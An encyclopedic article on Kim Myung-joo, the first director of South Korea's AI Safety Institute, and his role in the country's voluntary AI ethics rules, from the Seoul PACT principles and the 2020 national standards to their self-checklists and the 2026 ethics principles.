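# Kim Myung-joo's role in South Korean AI ethics forums and standards

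## Who Kim Myung-joo is and how South Korea makes AI ethics policy

Kim Myung-joo (김명주, also romanised Kim Myuhng-joo) is a South Korean computer scientist and a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. In November 2024 he became the first director of the South Korean government's AI Safety Institute, which studies the risks of artificial intelligence and evaluates AI systems for them. Before that he sat on, and sometimes led, the expert groups that advise the government on AI ethics.

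The ethics rules the government issued in those years are voluntary. They include the Seoul PACT principles, which entered government guidelines in 2018, and the national AI ethics standards of December 2020, which organisations can apply using a self-checklist. In February 2022 the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for AI policy, launched the AI Ethics Policy Forum, with Kim as chair, to discuss how to put such rules into practice. The National Assembly passed South Korea's first general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, after Kim had moved to the institute. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

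### Career and public offices

Kim earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Seoul National University. He seems to have moved from computer security to internet ethics and then to AI ethics. According to the official biography in Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*, he helped establish the Korea Society of Internet Ethics in 2012 and later served as its president. Since 2019 he has led the Right AI with Security & Ethics Research Center (RAISE).

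He has also been president of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence and Ethics (IAAE). In December 2026, 박상혁 (Park Sang-hyuk, 2026) interviewed Jeon Chang-bae as chair of the association's board in *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*, so anyone tracing Kim's opinions through the association has to check which officer is speaking.

He served as a government-appointed expert in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). South Korea and fourteen other founding members launched GPAI in June 2020 to carry out the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

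His advisory posts in South Korea are harder to date than his degrees. The institute's biography lists several of them in one sentence beginning "Since 2016", without individual years. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* and MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024), both news accounts of his appointment, help a little with the dates. Cha also gives the forum's launch date in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'... AI Companies and Government Gather to Discuss*.

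| Advisory post | Date in the official biography | Support elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee member, Intelligent Information Society | 2016 or later | Biography only |
| Chair, AI Ethics Policy Forum | 2016 or later | The Asia Business Daily confirms the post without a date; the forum began in February 2022 (Cha) |
| Head, Digital Competency Enhancement Division, Digital Inclusion Forum | 2016 or later | Biography only |
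| Government-appointed expert, GPAI | "Recently" | In post by 12 November 2024 (MLex) |
| Vice-chair, Korea Copyright Commission | Current, no start date | Biography only |
| Head, Digital Dysfunction Division, Digital Inclusion Forum | Current, no start date | Biography only |

Kim cannot have chaired the forum before February 2022, because it did not exist, so "since 2016" marks the start of his advisory work as a whole and is little help in dating any single job. The years 2012 and 2019 also come only from the biography. The institute that Kim directs publishes it, so it should be treated as a CV, though that is no reason to doubt the dates. His appointment on 12 November 2024 is much better documented, since the ministry announced it and the press reported it the same day.

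### How the ministry and its agencies write an ethics rule

Three organisations do most of the drafting for the ministry. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state policy research institute, drafted the 2020 ethics standards and the self-checklist with the ministry. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public agency, co-published the 2018 guidelines and hosts the Digital Inclusion Forum, where Kim headed two divisions. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, produces the most technical material, guidebooks for engineers on building trustworthy AI, some of them for particular sectors.

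Outside experts like Kim serve as advisers. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of South Korean AI governance, describes how this worked for the 2020 standards. In December 2019 the government published a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which planned standards for trustworthy AI but didn't specify their content. An expert group then compared the main sets of principles from South Korea and abroad, published a draft, and collected opinions from interested parties. Park and colleagues say the consultation took a year, but the finished text came only about a year after the strategy, so the consultation must have overlapped with the drafting. On 23 December 2020 the ministries jointly issued the standards, without a National Assembly vote, at a plenary meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which by then acted as the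 national AI committee.

After that it is up to companies, though the government still engages them through a mix of incentives, administrative guidance and direct dialogue, according to Park and colleagues. In May 2023, for instance, the ministry's second vice minister met KISDI, TTA, Naver and LG at a company in Seoul to discuss ethics and reliability measures in response to ChatGPT and similar systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics*.

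SK Telecom, the largest mobile carrier, announced seven values for AI in May 2021 and turned them into a checklist for its own products. Samsung, Naver, Kakao and LG have their own principles too. Park and colleagues treat the similarity between company rules and government guidance as evidence of government influence. That inference is shaky, because they also find that the government's 2020 standards largely followed principles already in circulation around the world, which companies could have read directly. The evidence is stronger for LG, which states in *‘유네스코 AI 윤리 글로벌 포럼’에 국내 기업 유일 참가*, a release about a UNESCO ethics forum, that its AI ethics report incorporates the 2020 standards, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the government's 2023 Digital Bill of Rights.

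The ministry still works this way. In April 2026 it launched an AI Social Policy Forum with KISDI and NIA. The forum has 42 expert members, and Lee Sang-wook, a philosopher at Hanyang University, chairs it. DigitalToday reports that the forum will set an agenda, gather opinions from the National Assembly, the ministries and the public, and then propose policy responses.

One adviser's influence is hard to measure because the process leaves few traces of who wrote what. Ministries and agencies publish the results under their own names. Park and colleagues likewise credit institutions and an unnamed expert group in their account of the 2018 and 2020 documents. A seat on a panel is therefore weak evidence that an adviser wrote any particular sentence.

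### Voluntary rules, technical standards and law

The English phrase "ethics standards" is a little misleading. The Korean title of the 2020 document uses the word *gijun* (기준), meaning a criterion or yardstick, whereas a technical standard is a *pyojun* (표준). In South Korea, a national standard is a specification that the government's standards agency adopts and publishes under the KS mark, while an industry standard is agreed by the members of an association such as TTA. Like ethics rules, both kinds are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but a technical standard is precise enough for an engineer to check a product against it.

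In November 2025 the state Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) announced progress on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a South Korean-led specification for testing AI systems. It covers test methods for data quality, model performance and bias throughout a system's life. A laboratory can run these tests and report a result, but it cannot test for "publicness", one of the four PACT principles, until somebody decides what that means for a given product.

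A law, by contrast, binds everyone it covers, and an authority can punish a breach. In December 2020, the same month the ministries issued the ethics standards, the start-up ScatterLab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old student. Hundreds of thousands of people tried it within weeks, and it made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. The privacy authority opened an investigation in January 2021 and imposed fines and corrective measures in April under the Personal Information Protection Act. ScatterLab had collected users' conversations through its other services without proper consent and trained the chatbot on them. The authority could not have fined anyone under the ethics standards. The discriminatory remarks caused much of the public anger, but they are not among the violations that Park and colleagues report.

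Members of the National Assembly had been trying to write a law on AI since 2017. Park and colleagues list six bills from the Assembly term that ended in May 2020. Most aimed to promote the technology, and all six lapsed. Later bills differed in how far they would bind developers. One from July 2021 called only for developers to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy, while another from that November set specific duties for "high-risk" systems.

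The full Korean title of the AI Basic Act of December 2024 names both purposes, developing AI and building a foundation for trust. Venture Square's *Google Korea, In-depth Discussion of Core Issues of AI Basic Law* summarises the Act's central category, "high-impact AI", as systems in eleven fields that can seriously affect human life, safety or basic rights. Critics found the category's boundaries vague. In a January 2025 interview for The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*, Kim said that criteria were needed to define the category, along with guidelines to help companies comply.

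Ethics principles can also become law. The content of the PACT principles is now in Article 62(1) of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation. The ministries have also continued to issue ethics documents since the new law. On 21 August 2026 they jointly issued *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles, a set of common values for developing and using AI.

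Kim's institute is part of the voluntary side of South Korea's AI policy. At its opening on 27 November 2024, he described it as a support for companies "rather than working as a regulatory body", in the words of The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation* reported that it had eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have about thirty, while its British equivalent had some 130. Kim Myung-joo held the same position in an interview with 김동원 (Kim Dong-won, 2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, where he explained that the institute neither approves nor stops the release of an AI system, but supplies evidence on which companies and the government decide. He added that developers do not let evaluators in just because they ask, and that the institute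 needs diplomacy and formal rules to get access to models before release.

### From the 2016 master plan to the November 2024 appointment

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game go. Park and colleagues regard the match as one of the main triggers for the country's debate on AI governance. The public mood afterwards was mostly one of fascination, and officials worried more about stifling a new industry than about its harms. The main policy documents of the next eight years were these:

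- **December 2016:** the ministries adopt a master plan for an "intelligent information society" and make an ethical and legal framework one of its main tasks.
- **2018:** the ministry, NIA and the Information Culture Forum publish ethics guidelines and a charter with the PACT principles.
- **2019:** KISDI and the Korea Communications Commission announce seven principles for a "user-centred" information society.
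- **December 2019:** the government publishes its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence.
- **December 2020:** the ministries issue the national AI ethics standards.
- **May 2021:** the government sets out how to carry the standards into practice, through education, a checklist and a public forum.
- **February 2022:** the ministry launches the AI Ethics Policy Forum.
- **2023:** the ministry and TTA publish guidebooks for particular industries, and the government issues its Digital Bill of Rights.

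South Korea's AI safety institute grew out of the AI Seoul Summit, which the country co-hosted in May 2024. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced that the government would open the institute at ETRI, as Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reports. Officials studied the British, American and Japanese institutes, and a preparatory committee planned three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology. In October the government was still looking for a director, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

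The ministry named Kim on 12 November for a three-year term ending on 11 November 2027. It described him as an expert in ethical and trustworthy AI with a background in computer engineering. According to The Asia Business Daily's report of the announcement, he had promoted safe and responsible AI as head of RAISE, president of the IAAE and chair of the AI Ethics Policy Forum. MLex's summary of the ministry's statement adds his computer science degrees and his membership of GPAI, and because of these the ministry expected him to lead South Korea's part in international cooperation on AI safety. Both accounts justify his appointment by his expertise and the offices he had held, and neither mentions a rule that he drafted.

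## Seoul PACT: four principles and 38 guidelines

Seoul PACT is a short code of AI ethics with four principles: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. It is the best-documented part of Kim's ethics work because he published an academic paper on it in 2019. The principles had already appeared in April 2018, in government-backed guidelines that carried only the names of institutions.

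### The 2018 guidelines and the 2019 paper

The guidelines were for an "intelligent information society", the government's term at the time for a society that runs on AI and related technologies. NIA presented a draft in 2017, according to Bae Jin-a's (배진아, 2020) master's thesis on teaching AI ethics, *프로젝트기반 인공지능 윤리교육 프로그램 개발*. Yang (2018) writes in *Safety Issues of Artificial Intelligence and Policy Responses* that the Information Culture Forum produced the final version over about two years, with the ministry's support. The forum had 25 members from universities, research institutes and the private sector. Under the four principles, they wrote 38 detailed guidelines for developers, suppliers and users, arranged by stage of development or use. A companion charter came out the same year. The government hoped the guidelines and charter would help companies regulate themselves.

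Sixteen months later, Kim (2019) proposed what he called "a new artificial intelligence ethics" in *Seoul PACT*, a twelve-page paper in the August 2019 issue of the Journal of the Korea Society of IT Services. The framework was not new, since the 2018 guidelines had the same four principles, the same three groups of people and the same number of detailed guidelines, 38. The wording of the two lists could still differ, but Kim probably did not reach that number independently.

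It is unclear how much of Seoul PACT is Kim's own work. Korea AISI's official biography credits him with "introducing" it, which could mean that he devised the principles or that he brought them to the public. The rest of the sentence is about raising public understanding of AI ethics, which fits the second meaning slightly better. The most likely explanation is that Kim worked on the 2018 text, perhaps designed its structure, and then wrote it up as a paper. His seat on the ethics committee for the intelligent information society would fit that, but neither Yang nor Bae names him in describing the guidelines. Both descriptions also omit the word "Seoul", so Kim may have added the place name himself. Kim is the sole author of the paper, so its argument against earlier codes and its worked example of a government that uses AI can safely be credited to him.

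In 2017, before the guidelines came out, Kim published a ten-page article in the magazine 정보와 통신 (Information and Communications) titled "인공지능 윤리의 필요성과 국내외 동향" ("The need for AI ethics and trends in Korea and abroad"). He cites it in the 2019 paper, whose abstract opens with the same two subjects, the risks of AI and what governments and public bodies had proposed to do about them. The 2017 article's title does not show that he had the four principles by then.

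The biography also calls Seoul PACT "Korea's first AI ethics declaration", but whether it was first depends on what one counts. The messaging company Kakao published an ethics charter for its algorithms on 31 January 2018, more than two months before the guidelines. *'인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인'의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황*, the Center for Research Ethics Information's overview of South Korean responses to AI ethics, describes Kakao's charter as the first in the country's industry. PACT could still be the first from a public body, or the first overall if the NIA draft of 2017 already contained the four principles.

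### What the four principles require

Bae reproduces the definitions from the 2018 guidelines, along with three keywords for each principle. In translation they come to this:

| Principle | What it requires | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Publicness (공공성) | The technology should help as many people as possible, and people should share the prosperity it creates widely, for the benefit of all humanity | Fairness, no discrimination, guaranteed access |
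| Accountability (책무성) | Those involved should divide responsibility for accidents clearly and meet social duties such as sharing safety information and protecting users' rights and interests | Responsibility, ethical procedures, risk prevention |
| Controllability (통제성) | They should prepare human control and measures against malfunction in advance, and give users as much choice as possible over whether and how to use the technology | Ability to control, risk management, user initiative |
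| Transparency (투명성) | They should try to reflect the opinions of users, consumers and citizens in development and design, disclose expected risks of use, and handle personal data appropriately throughout | Explainability, sharing risk information, user and citizen participation |

"Publicness" is closest in meaning to fairness, one of its keywords, and has little to do with publicity or state ownership. It is broader than fairness because it also covers access. A bank's lending model could be fair in the sense of treating every applicant alike and still fail on access if people without a smartphone can't use it. The second half of the definition, about sharing prosperity, reads more like an aim for tax or welfare policy.

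Under the accountability principle, the parties should settle who is responsible before an accident, and they have continuing duties such as sharing safety information. This differs from legal liability, which concerns who pays after something has gone wrong. The definition doesn't include a method for assigning responsibility. If a self-driving car hits someone, for example, it provides no rule for dividing the blame between the manufacturer, the operator and the person in the driver's seat. This is a large omission, since Yang considers responsibility for accidents the biggest regulatory issue in the use of AI products.

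Controllability overlaps with safety, but a system can behave safely for years even if no one can stop it. One of Yang's examples is Hanmag Investment & Securities, a South Korean broker whose automated trading system sold products worth 16 million won for 250,000 won in 2013. It lost 46 billion won in two minutes, and the company went bankrupt. Staff who could switch the system off would have been little help at that speed. The firm needed a limit that worked without them, which is presumably the sort of thing the guidelines mean by preparing for malfunction in advance.

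The definition also covers control by users. A company that has complete control over its recommendation system but gives customers no say in what they see would meet only half of the principle.

The Seoul PACT defines transparency mostly in terms of how an organisation behaves, whom it consults and which risks it makes public, so a developer with an entirely opaque model could meet most of the definition. People usually associate AI transparency with explainability, the ability to say why a model produced a particular result. Explainability is among the keywords, but the definition itself contains no duty to explain a result. Doing so is difficult with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, because the model picks out its own features from the data and combines them in very complex ways.

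### Kim's two complaints about earlier codes

Kim argues that most earlier codes concentrate on developers, which leaves out too many people in a society where almost everyone will deal with AI. Kim also argues that the codes start from a large number of principles, which makes it hard to derive guidelines for a particular organisation's situation.

The codes that Bae reviews largely support Kim's complaint about developers. The thirteen principles of the European robotics network EURON, from 2007, were a guide for people who build robots. Japan's nine AI development principles list what developers should look out for. Kakao's charter is a set of promises about the company's own conduct. Kim claimed only that "most" codes had this fault, and there were exceptions by the time he wrote, such as a 2018 Japanese draft of principles for the use of AI.

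It is debatable whether a code of ethics for developers should also cover users. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, appears in Kim's reference list. Some users deliberately fed it hateful material, it began repeating such things, and Microsoft withdrew it after sixteen hours. A code for developers would not apply to those users. Bae nevertheless blames the development process, because the developers had not thought about how such a system learns and what ethical problems would follow. Her argument has some merit, since Microsoft could change the chatbot but nobody could make every internet user behave. Rules for users also would not have prevented Google's photo software from labelling black people as gorillas.

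Giving users duties risks letting companies shift blame onto people who cannot inspect or alter a model. The 2018 definitions mostly avoid this because they describe users as people with rights to protect, choices to make and opinions to offer. Yang also lists stronger powers for users among the government's aims. The ministries' 2026 principles still address users and call them "responsible parties", as Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) reports.

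To replace the long lists, Kim defines three "primitive members" of society: the developer, the supplier and the user. These are roles, so one person or organisation can have several at once. He then provides 38 "canonical" guidelines, based on the four principles and applicable to the three roles. An organisation identifies its roles and combines the guidelines for each. For example, a company that builds and sells an AI system but doesn't use it needs the developer and supplier guidelines. This covers all seven possible combinations of roles without a separate code for each.

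The method is neat, as one might expect from a computer scientist, but it depends on people being able to tell the roles apart. A company that further trains somebody else's model on its own data and sells the result is clearly a supplier, but it is less clear whether it is also a developer. If the company says it isn't, it escapes a whole set of guidelines, and nobody is there to correct it because the scheme is voluntary.

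### Whether four principles are enough

Seoul PACT's four principles are easier to remember than the 23 that AI researchers drew up at Asilomar, California, in 2017. But each principle has three keywords, so the four contain twelve ideas, about as many as EURON's thirteen and more than Japan's nine.

Fairness, safety and privacy are common concerns, but none has its own principle in PACT. Fairness appears as a keyword under publicness. Safety is split between accountability, which covers safety information and risk prevention, and controllability, which covers malfunctions. These are sensible precautions, but neither definition requires a product to reach any level of safety before people use it.

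The PACT definitions are weakest on privacy. The definition of transparency ends by asking organisations to handle personal data "appropriately", without setting a standard. Privacy also fits poorly under a principle about disclosure, because it often requires an organisation to collect or reveal less. An app could be fully open about recording everything its users say and still record all of it. Japan's development principles list privacy separately, along with safety and security (protection against attack). The PACT definitions omit security, which is surprising in a framework associated with a professor of information security, although it would fit under risk management.

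The short list of principles is defensible because the 38 guidelines beneath it can cover privacy or security in any amount of detail. That defence is reasonable for an engineer who works through all 38, but weaker for the public, who will mostly hear only the names of the four principles. A concern that isn't named is easier to forget, and it is harder for a critic to point out that a company has neglected it.

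Later official lists have been longer. The ministries' 2020 standards have three principles and ten requirements. Slides from Kim's own institute, Korea AISI (2025), list eight concerns that have come up as the technology has developed, with separate entries for fairness and safety. Accountability, controllability and transparency remain, but publicness is gone. Transparency has also changed its meaning, because the slides pair it with the question of whether people can tell AI output from the real thing. That question hardly came up in 2018, and the old definition, about consultation and disclosure of risks, doesn't quite cover it.

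### A government with three roles

KISDI, itself part of the policy system, also criticised the 2018 documents. In October 2018 it argued that the guidelines and the charter were still general norms, according to the Center for Research Ethics Information. It wanted AI ethics worked out for particular uses, and examined self-driving cars, medical AI, automated investment advice and autonomous weapons. Kim's paper also moves from the general to the particular, but it distinguishes between organisations rather than uses of the technology.

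Kim chose the South Korean government as his example because it was preparing to use AI in its online public services. The idea may have come from a 2018 study of ethical standards for AI in e-government, carried out for the interior ministry by the Korea Society of Internet Ethics, which Kim had helped to establish. The study covered the same subject, and his paper came out the following year, but the Center for Research Ethics Information does not name the researchers, so Kim's involvement is a guess.

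Kim treats the government as a "special member" and derives a full set of guidelines for it from PACT. The abstract outlines the method and result but does not list the individual guidelines. In a hypothetical case, a ministry that wants an AI system to screen housing benefit applications would first list its roles, then work out what the four principles require in each one. The duties below are illustrations based on the 2018 definitions, and Kim's own wording may differ.

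| Role | What the ministry does | Examples of what PACT would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its engineers train the model on past decisions | Check the model for discrimination; build in a way to stop it; take citizens' opinions on the design |
| Supplier | It offers the service to the public | Keep the service open to people who struggle with computers; publish the known risks; name the office responsible for wrongful refusals |
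| User | Its officials rely on the model's scores | Overrule the model when it is wrong; report malfunctions; handle applicants' data properly |

Finally, the ministry combines the three sets and removes duplicates. For instance, proper handling of data applies in all three roles and needs to appear only once.

If the ministry bought the system from a company instead, the developer's guidelines would apply to the company, and the ministry would keep the other two sets. The ministry would then depend on the company to disclose risks before it could publish them. PACT gives the ministry no power to demand this information, so it would have to require disclosure in the contract.

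A buyer and a vendor can divide responsibility and have reason to watch each other, but a ministry that is developer, supplier and user has no other party to do this with. User choice is also harder in government. A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks, but someone who needs housing benefit can get it only from the state. For that person, choice would have to mean something like the right to have an official handle the case.

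The three roles also leave out some people whom AI affects. If an applicant fills in a paper form, an official may still type her details into an AI system and get a score, even though she didn't develop the system, supply it or, in any ordinary sense, use it. Of the four definitions, only transparency mentions citizens as well as users, and it offers them a say in the design but no way to challenge a score. Kim has since raised the general problem himself. The headline of Kim Dong-won's 2026 interview with him includes the warning that people who don't use AI become victims too.

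## The 2020 national AI ethics standards and their self-checklists

Two years after the PACT guidelines came out, the ministry began work on the broader AI ethics standards of December 2020. The standards have three principles and ten requirements, which KISDI and the ministry later turned into a self-checklist for companies. Kim discussed a draft of the checklist at a public seminar in 2021. No account of the standards or the checklist names him as an author.

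### From the November draft to adoption

According to the ministry's announcement of the standards, a research group of AI and ethics specialists started work in April 2020. The group related existing codes to theories in moral philosophy and wrote a draft, and the ministry then spent three months collecting opinions from academics, companies and civic groups. Park and colleagues' history instead describes a year of consultation, perhaps because it counts from the national strategy of December 2019.

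The ministry released the draft on 27 November, held a public hearing ten days later, on 7 December, and presented the finished text on 23 December, sixteen days after the hearing. It credits the consultation with the idea for the checklists, which it promised to write for developers, suppliers and users.

The announcement does not list the research group's members. Kim would have been an obvious person to invite or consult, but his involvement is only a guess.

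### Three principles and ten requirements

The standards put "humanity" (인간성) above everything else, and three principles follow from it. The first, human dignity, means that people have a value no machine can replace, and that AI must not harm their lives or their physical or mental health. The second, the common good of society, means the well-being of as many people as possible, including access to AI for vulnerable groups. The third is that technology should be fit for its purpose as a tool for human life, and that people should develop and use it ethically. This principle also includes promoting AI development, which is unusual for an ethical principle but typical of a ministry responsible for the industry.

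The ten requirements are more specific:

| Requirement | Main content |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect the rights found in democratic values and international human rights law |
| Privacy | Protect privacy at every stage and minimise misuse of personal data |
| Respect for diversity | Minimise bias and discrimination by sex, age, disability, region and so on; give vulnerable groups access |
| Prevention of harm | Never use AI in order to harm people; try to prepare for its risks |
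| Publicness | Use AI for the common interest as well as personal happiness; educate people about it |
| Solidarity | Consider different groups and future generations; give everyone a fair chance to take part |
| Data management | Use data only for its intended purpose; control its quality to reduce bias |
| Accountability | Decide who is responsible, and divide responsibility clearly between designers, providers and users |
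| Safety | Prevent potential dangers; try to let users control a system that has clearly gone wrong |
| Transparency | Try to make AI as open and explainable as its use calls for; tell people beforehand about its use and risks |

Many of the provisions require companies only to make an effort. A company that looked into giving users an off switch and decided against it could argue that it had complied.

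The requirements can also conflict. For example, a hospital might want detailed patient records to check a model for bias, but collecting less data would better protect privacy. The ministries deliberately did not rank the requirements and left such cases to discussion among the people affected. This is reasonable for a document that covers every use of AI, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the people applying it.

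The ministries also wrote that they did not want to restrict research or unfairly burden companies seeking a legitimate profit. According to an appendix, the standards don't assume that AI is conscious or a person, and putting humans first is not meant to defend human selfishness towards other species.

### How the standards compare with PACT

All four PACT principles have a counterpart in the 2020 text. Publicness, accountability and transparency are among its ten requirements, and publicness keeps its Korean name, 공공성. Controllability no longer has its own heading and appears mainly in the line about user control under safety. That line is narrower than the PACT principle, which also let users choose whether to use the technology at all.

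In the 2020 standards, transparency covers explainability and telling people that they are dealing with AI, which is closer to the word's usual meaning than PACT's version. PACT's transparency principle included participation and personal data. The 2020 standards move participation to solidarity and personal data to the requirements on privacy and data management, which clearly improve on PACT's request to handle such data "appropriately".

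The research group probably knew about PACT, because the ministry had supported the 2018 guidelines. But the ministry's announcement mentions the OECD's 2019 recommendation and work by the European Union, not PACT. Accountability and transparency were also common in codes around the world by then, so the overlap is poor evidence that the group borrowed from PACT, let alone from Kim's 2019 paper.

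### From requirement to question

In early 2021 the ministry held a seminar on putting the standards into practice. Asia Economy's *Seeking Human-Centered AI* reports that the seminar's stated aim was to keep ethical issues from holding back a young industry. In May the government followed with a strategy for trustworthy AI, which treats trustworthiness as safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness. The self-checklist and the development guidebook resulted from that strategy.

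The checklist is for planners, managers and others who decide what an AI product will do, according to Jo in *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*. Its questions are based on the three principles and ten requirements. TTA's guidebook is for developers and researchers, and gives them technical requirements, items to verify and methods for verifying them. Both documents still had "draft" in their titles when they came out in 2022.

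Suppose an online lender plans to use AI to approve or refuse loans. The questions below illustrate how the checklist is meant to work in this case. They are based on the 2020 text, and the official wording may differ.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Principle | The common good of society |
| Requirement | Respect for diversity |
| Question on bias | Have you checked whether the service disadvantages applicants because of sex, age, disability or region? |
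| Question on access | Can people who struggle with smartphones apply in another way? |

The manager in charge of the service has to answer the question on bias. She asks the engineers to test the model, and they find that it approves 80% of younger applicants and 60% of older ones. She can now truthfully answer "yes", whether or not that result is acceptable, because the company has checked.

Fair treatment is also harder than it looks. If 80% of younger applicants and 60% of older ones would repay, a model that identified them perfectly would approve everyone who would repay, yet approval rates would differ by twenty points. To make the rates equal, the lender would have to refuse younger people who would repay or lend to older people who would not. The 2020 text requires fair treatment but doesn't specify whether that means equal approval rates or approving applicants according to whether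 they would repay, so somebody at the lender has to choose. The guidebook is more useful here because it covers how to test, although the choice is still not purely technical.

If the manager answers "no" to the question on access, the lender can add a telephone service, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. No outside body inspects the answers, and the standards carry no penalty. A written "no" might later embarrass the company by showing that it knew about the problem, which gives the manager a reason to answer "yes" in doubtful cases. The main benefit is that someone has to think about access before the launch, when changes are still cheap.

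A real lender would also have other rules to consider. In August 2022, for instance, South Korea's financial regulators and industry associations published a guide to AI in finance that covers governance and outsourcing.

### Kim at the November 2021 seminar

The ministry, KISDI and TTA presented drafts of the checklist, the guidebook and a framework for teaching AI ethics at the seminar in Seoul on 23 November 2021. KISDI researcher Moon A-ram introduced the checklist. Kim was one of eight discussants on the checklist panel, along with another professor, a lawyer from the firm Kim & Chang, a ministry official and representatives of start-ups, consumers, TTA and an industry association. He was not on the panels for the guidebook or the teaching framework.

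Jo lists Kim among the discussants but does not report what any of them said about the checklist. Kim may have suggested changes that KISDI adopted, or he may have approved of the draft as it was.

Kim's connection to a later KISDI project, the ethics impact assessment, is slightly better documented. In the assessment, the government examines how a type of AI product affects each of the ten requirements and then recommends policies. Lee Sang-wook, the philosopher who now chairs the AI Social Policy Forum, describes it in an August 2024 issue brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO. Kim and Moon had discussed a draft of the brief that June, and Lee thanks them for comments that greatly improved its section on international AI governance. The comments are not recorded, and because they concerned Lee's brief, they are not evidence that Kim helped design the assessment.

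### Three documents that look similar

At least three other South Korean documents are easy to mistake for the ethics checklist or the 2020 standards.

| Document | Date | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| AI privacy self-checklist (privacy authority) | May 2021 | Covers personal data only; includes legal duties |
| National standard (Korean Agency for Technology and Standards, KATS) | June 2023 | From the industry ministry; lists ethical issues to review |
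| Industry standard (TTA) | December 2023 | Fifteen requirements for trustworthy AI systems |

The privacy authority's document has the most confusing name, because it is also called a "self-checklist" (자율점검표). But it mixes recommendations with duties under the Personal Information Protection Act, and answering "no" on one of those duties can mean the company is breaking the law.

The KATS standard is also a checklist, with ten considerations compared with the 2020 text's ten requirements. Both lists include transparency, privacy and solidarity, but the KATS list adds convenience and autonomy. The standard is for developers, providers and users, according to Lee Kyung-min in *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist*. The headline's "first" makes sense only if it means the first formal national standard, since the science ministry's checklist was already available.

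TTA's standard is more closely related to the 2020 ethics standards. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it is based on them and on six sector guidebooks from 2022 and 2023. Its fifteen requirements include planning for risk, removing bias from training data, defending a model against attacks and building a safe mode. All fifteen are "mandatory" only in the sense that a system must meet every one to conform to the standard. The standard also lists controllability again, as one of twelve characteristics of a trustworthy system.

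Neither Lee's report nor Shin & Kim's note mentions Kim Myung-joo, and there is no sign that he helped to write either standard.

### What would persuade companies to use the checklist

*A Study on Policy Instrument* (2023), an academic paper, examined how the government could encourage companies to use the voluntary checklist. The research grew out of a 2022 project by KISDI and Seoul National University of Science and Technology, so one of the checklist's authors was helping to study how to promote it.

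The researchers interviewed AI companies and ranked the possible policies with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method for turning comparisons into weights. Participants compare two options at a time and judge how strongly they prefer one. Suppose a manager considers financial incentives twice as desirable as expert advice, and advice twice as desirable as regulation. If she is consistent, she will consider incentives four times as desirable as regulation. The ratio is 4:2:1, which gives weights of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method puts them in a matrix, calculates the weights that fit best (the matrix's principal eigenvector) and measures how far the answers contradict one another.

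The researchers assessed how desirable and feasible each policy was. Policies that encourage companies ranked above regulation, which the researchers advised approaching with caution. They recommended a consulting service staffed by experts from several fields, and support for developing products that follow the ethics standards. The abstract gives the ranking without the weights, so it does not show how large the gap was.

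Companies unsurprisingly prefer help to regulation. AHP measures preferences, and a popular policy may still change little. The researchers called for further work on how effective the policies are. Their recommendation of consulting is more convincing because it addresses a practical problem. The manager at the invented lender would need a statistician and probably a lawyer to answer the question on bias properly, and a small company may have neither.

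### The principles of August 2026

By 2026 the government had a new law and AI systems had changed a great deal. On 13 March the ministry assembled an advisory panel, whose members agreed that the 2020 standards needed a successor, according to DigitalToday. The ministry hoped to finish by June, but the first draft came out only in May and drew 116 written comments. In response the ministry made accountability a separate principle, as 최효경 (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026) reports in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*. The first draft oddly had no such principle, although both PACT and the 2020 standards had one.

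The ministry held a public forum on the second draft on 14 August, and the ministers responsible for science and technology approved the final text a week later. The Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles succeed the 2020 standards and have a legal basis in Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, according to 정현정 (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*. They are still voluntary, as the Act does not oblige anyone to follow them.

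Human dignity and the common good remain but are now called "values", and the sustainability of humanity replaces technology's fitness for purpose. Seven principles replace the ten requirements: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Publicness and solidarity no longer have their own headings. Controllability is now part of human-centredness, which also includes a new warning against relying too much on AI.

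The 2026 text also sets separate tasks for suppliers, users, and government and society. "Supplier" covers everyone involved in planning, developing, providing or running a system, which avoids PACT's difficulty in telling developers from suppliers. As in PACT, one organisation can have several roles.

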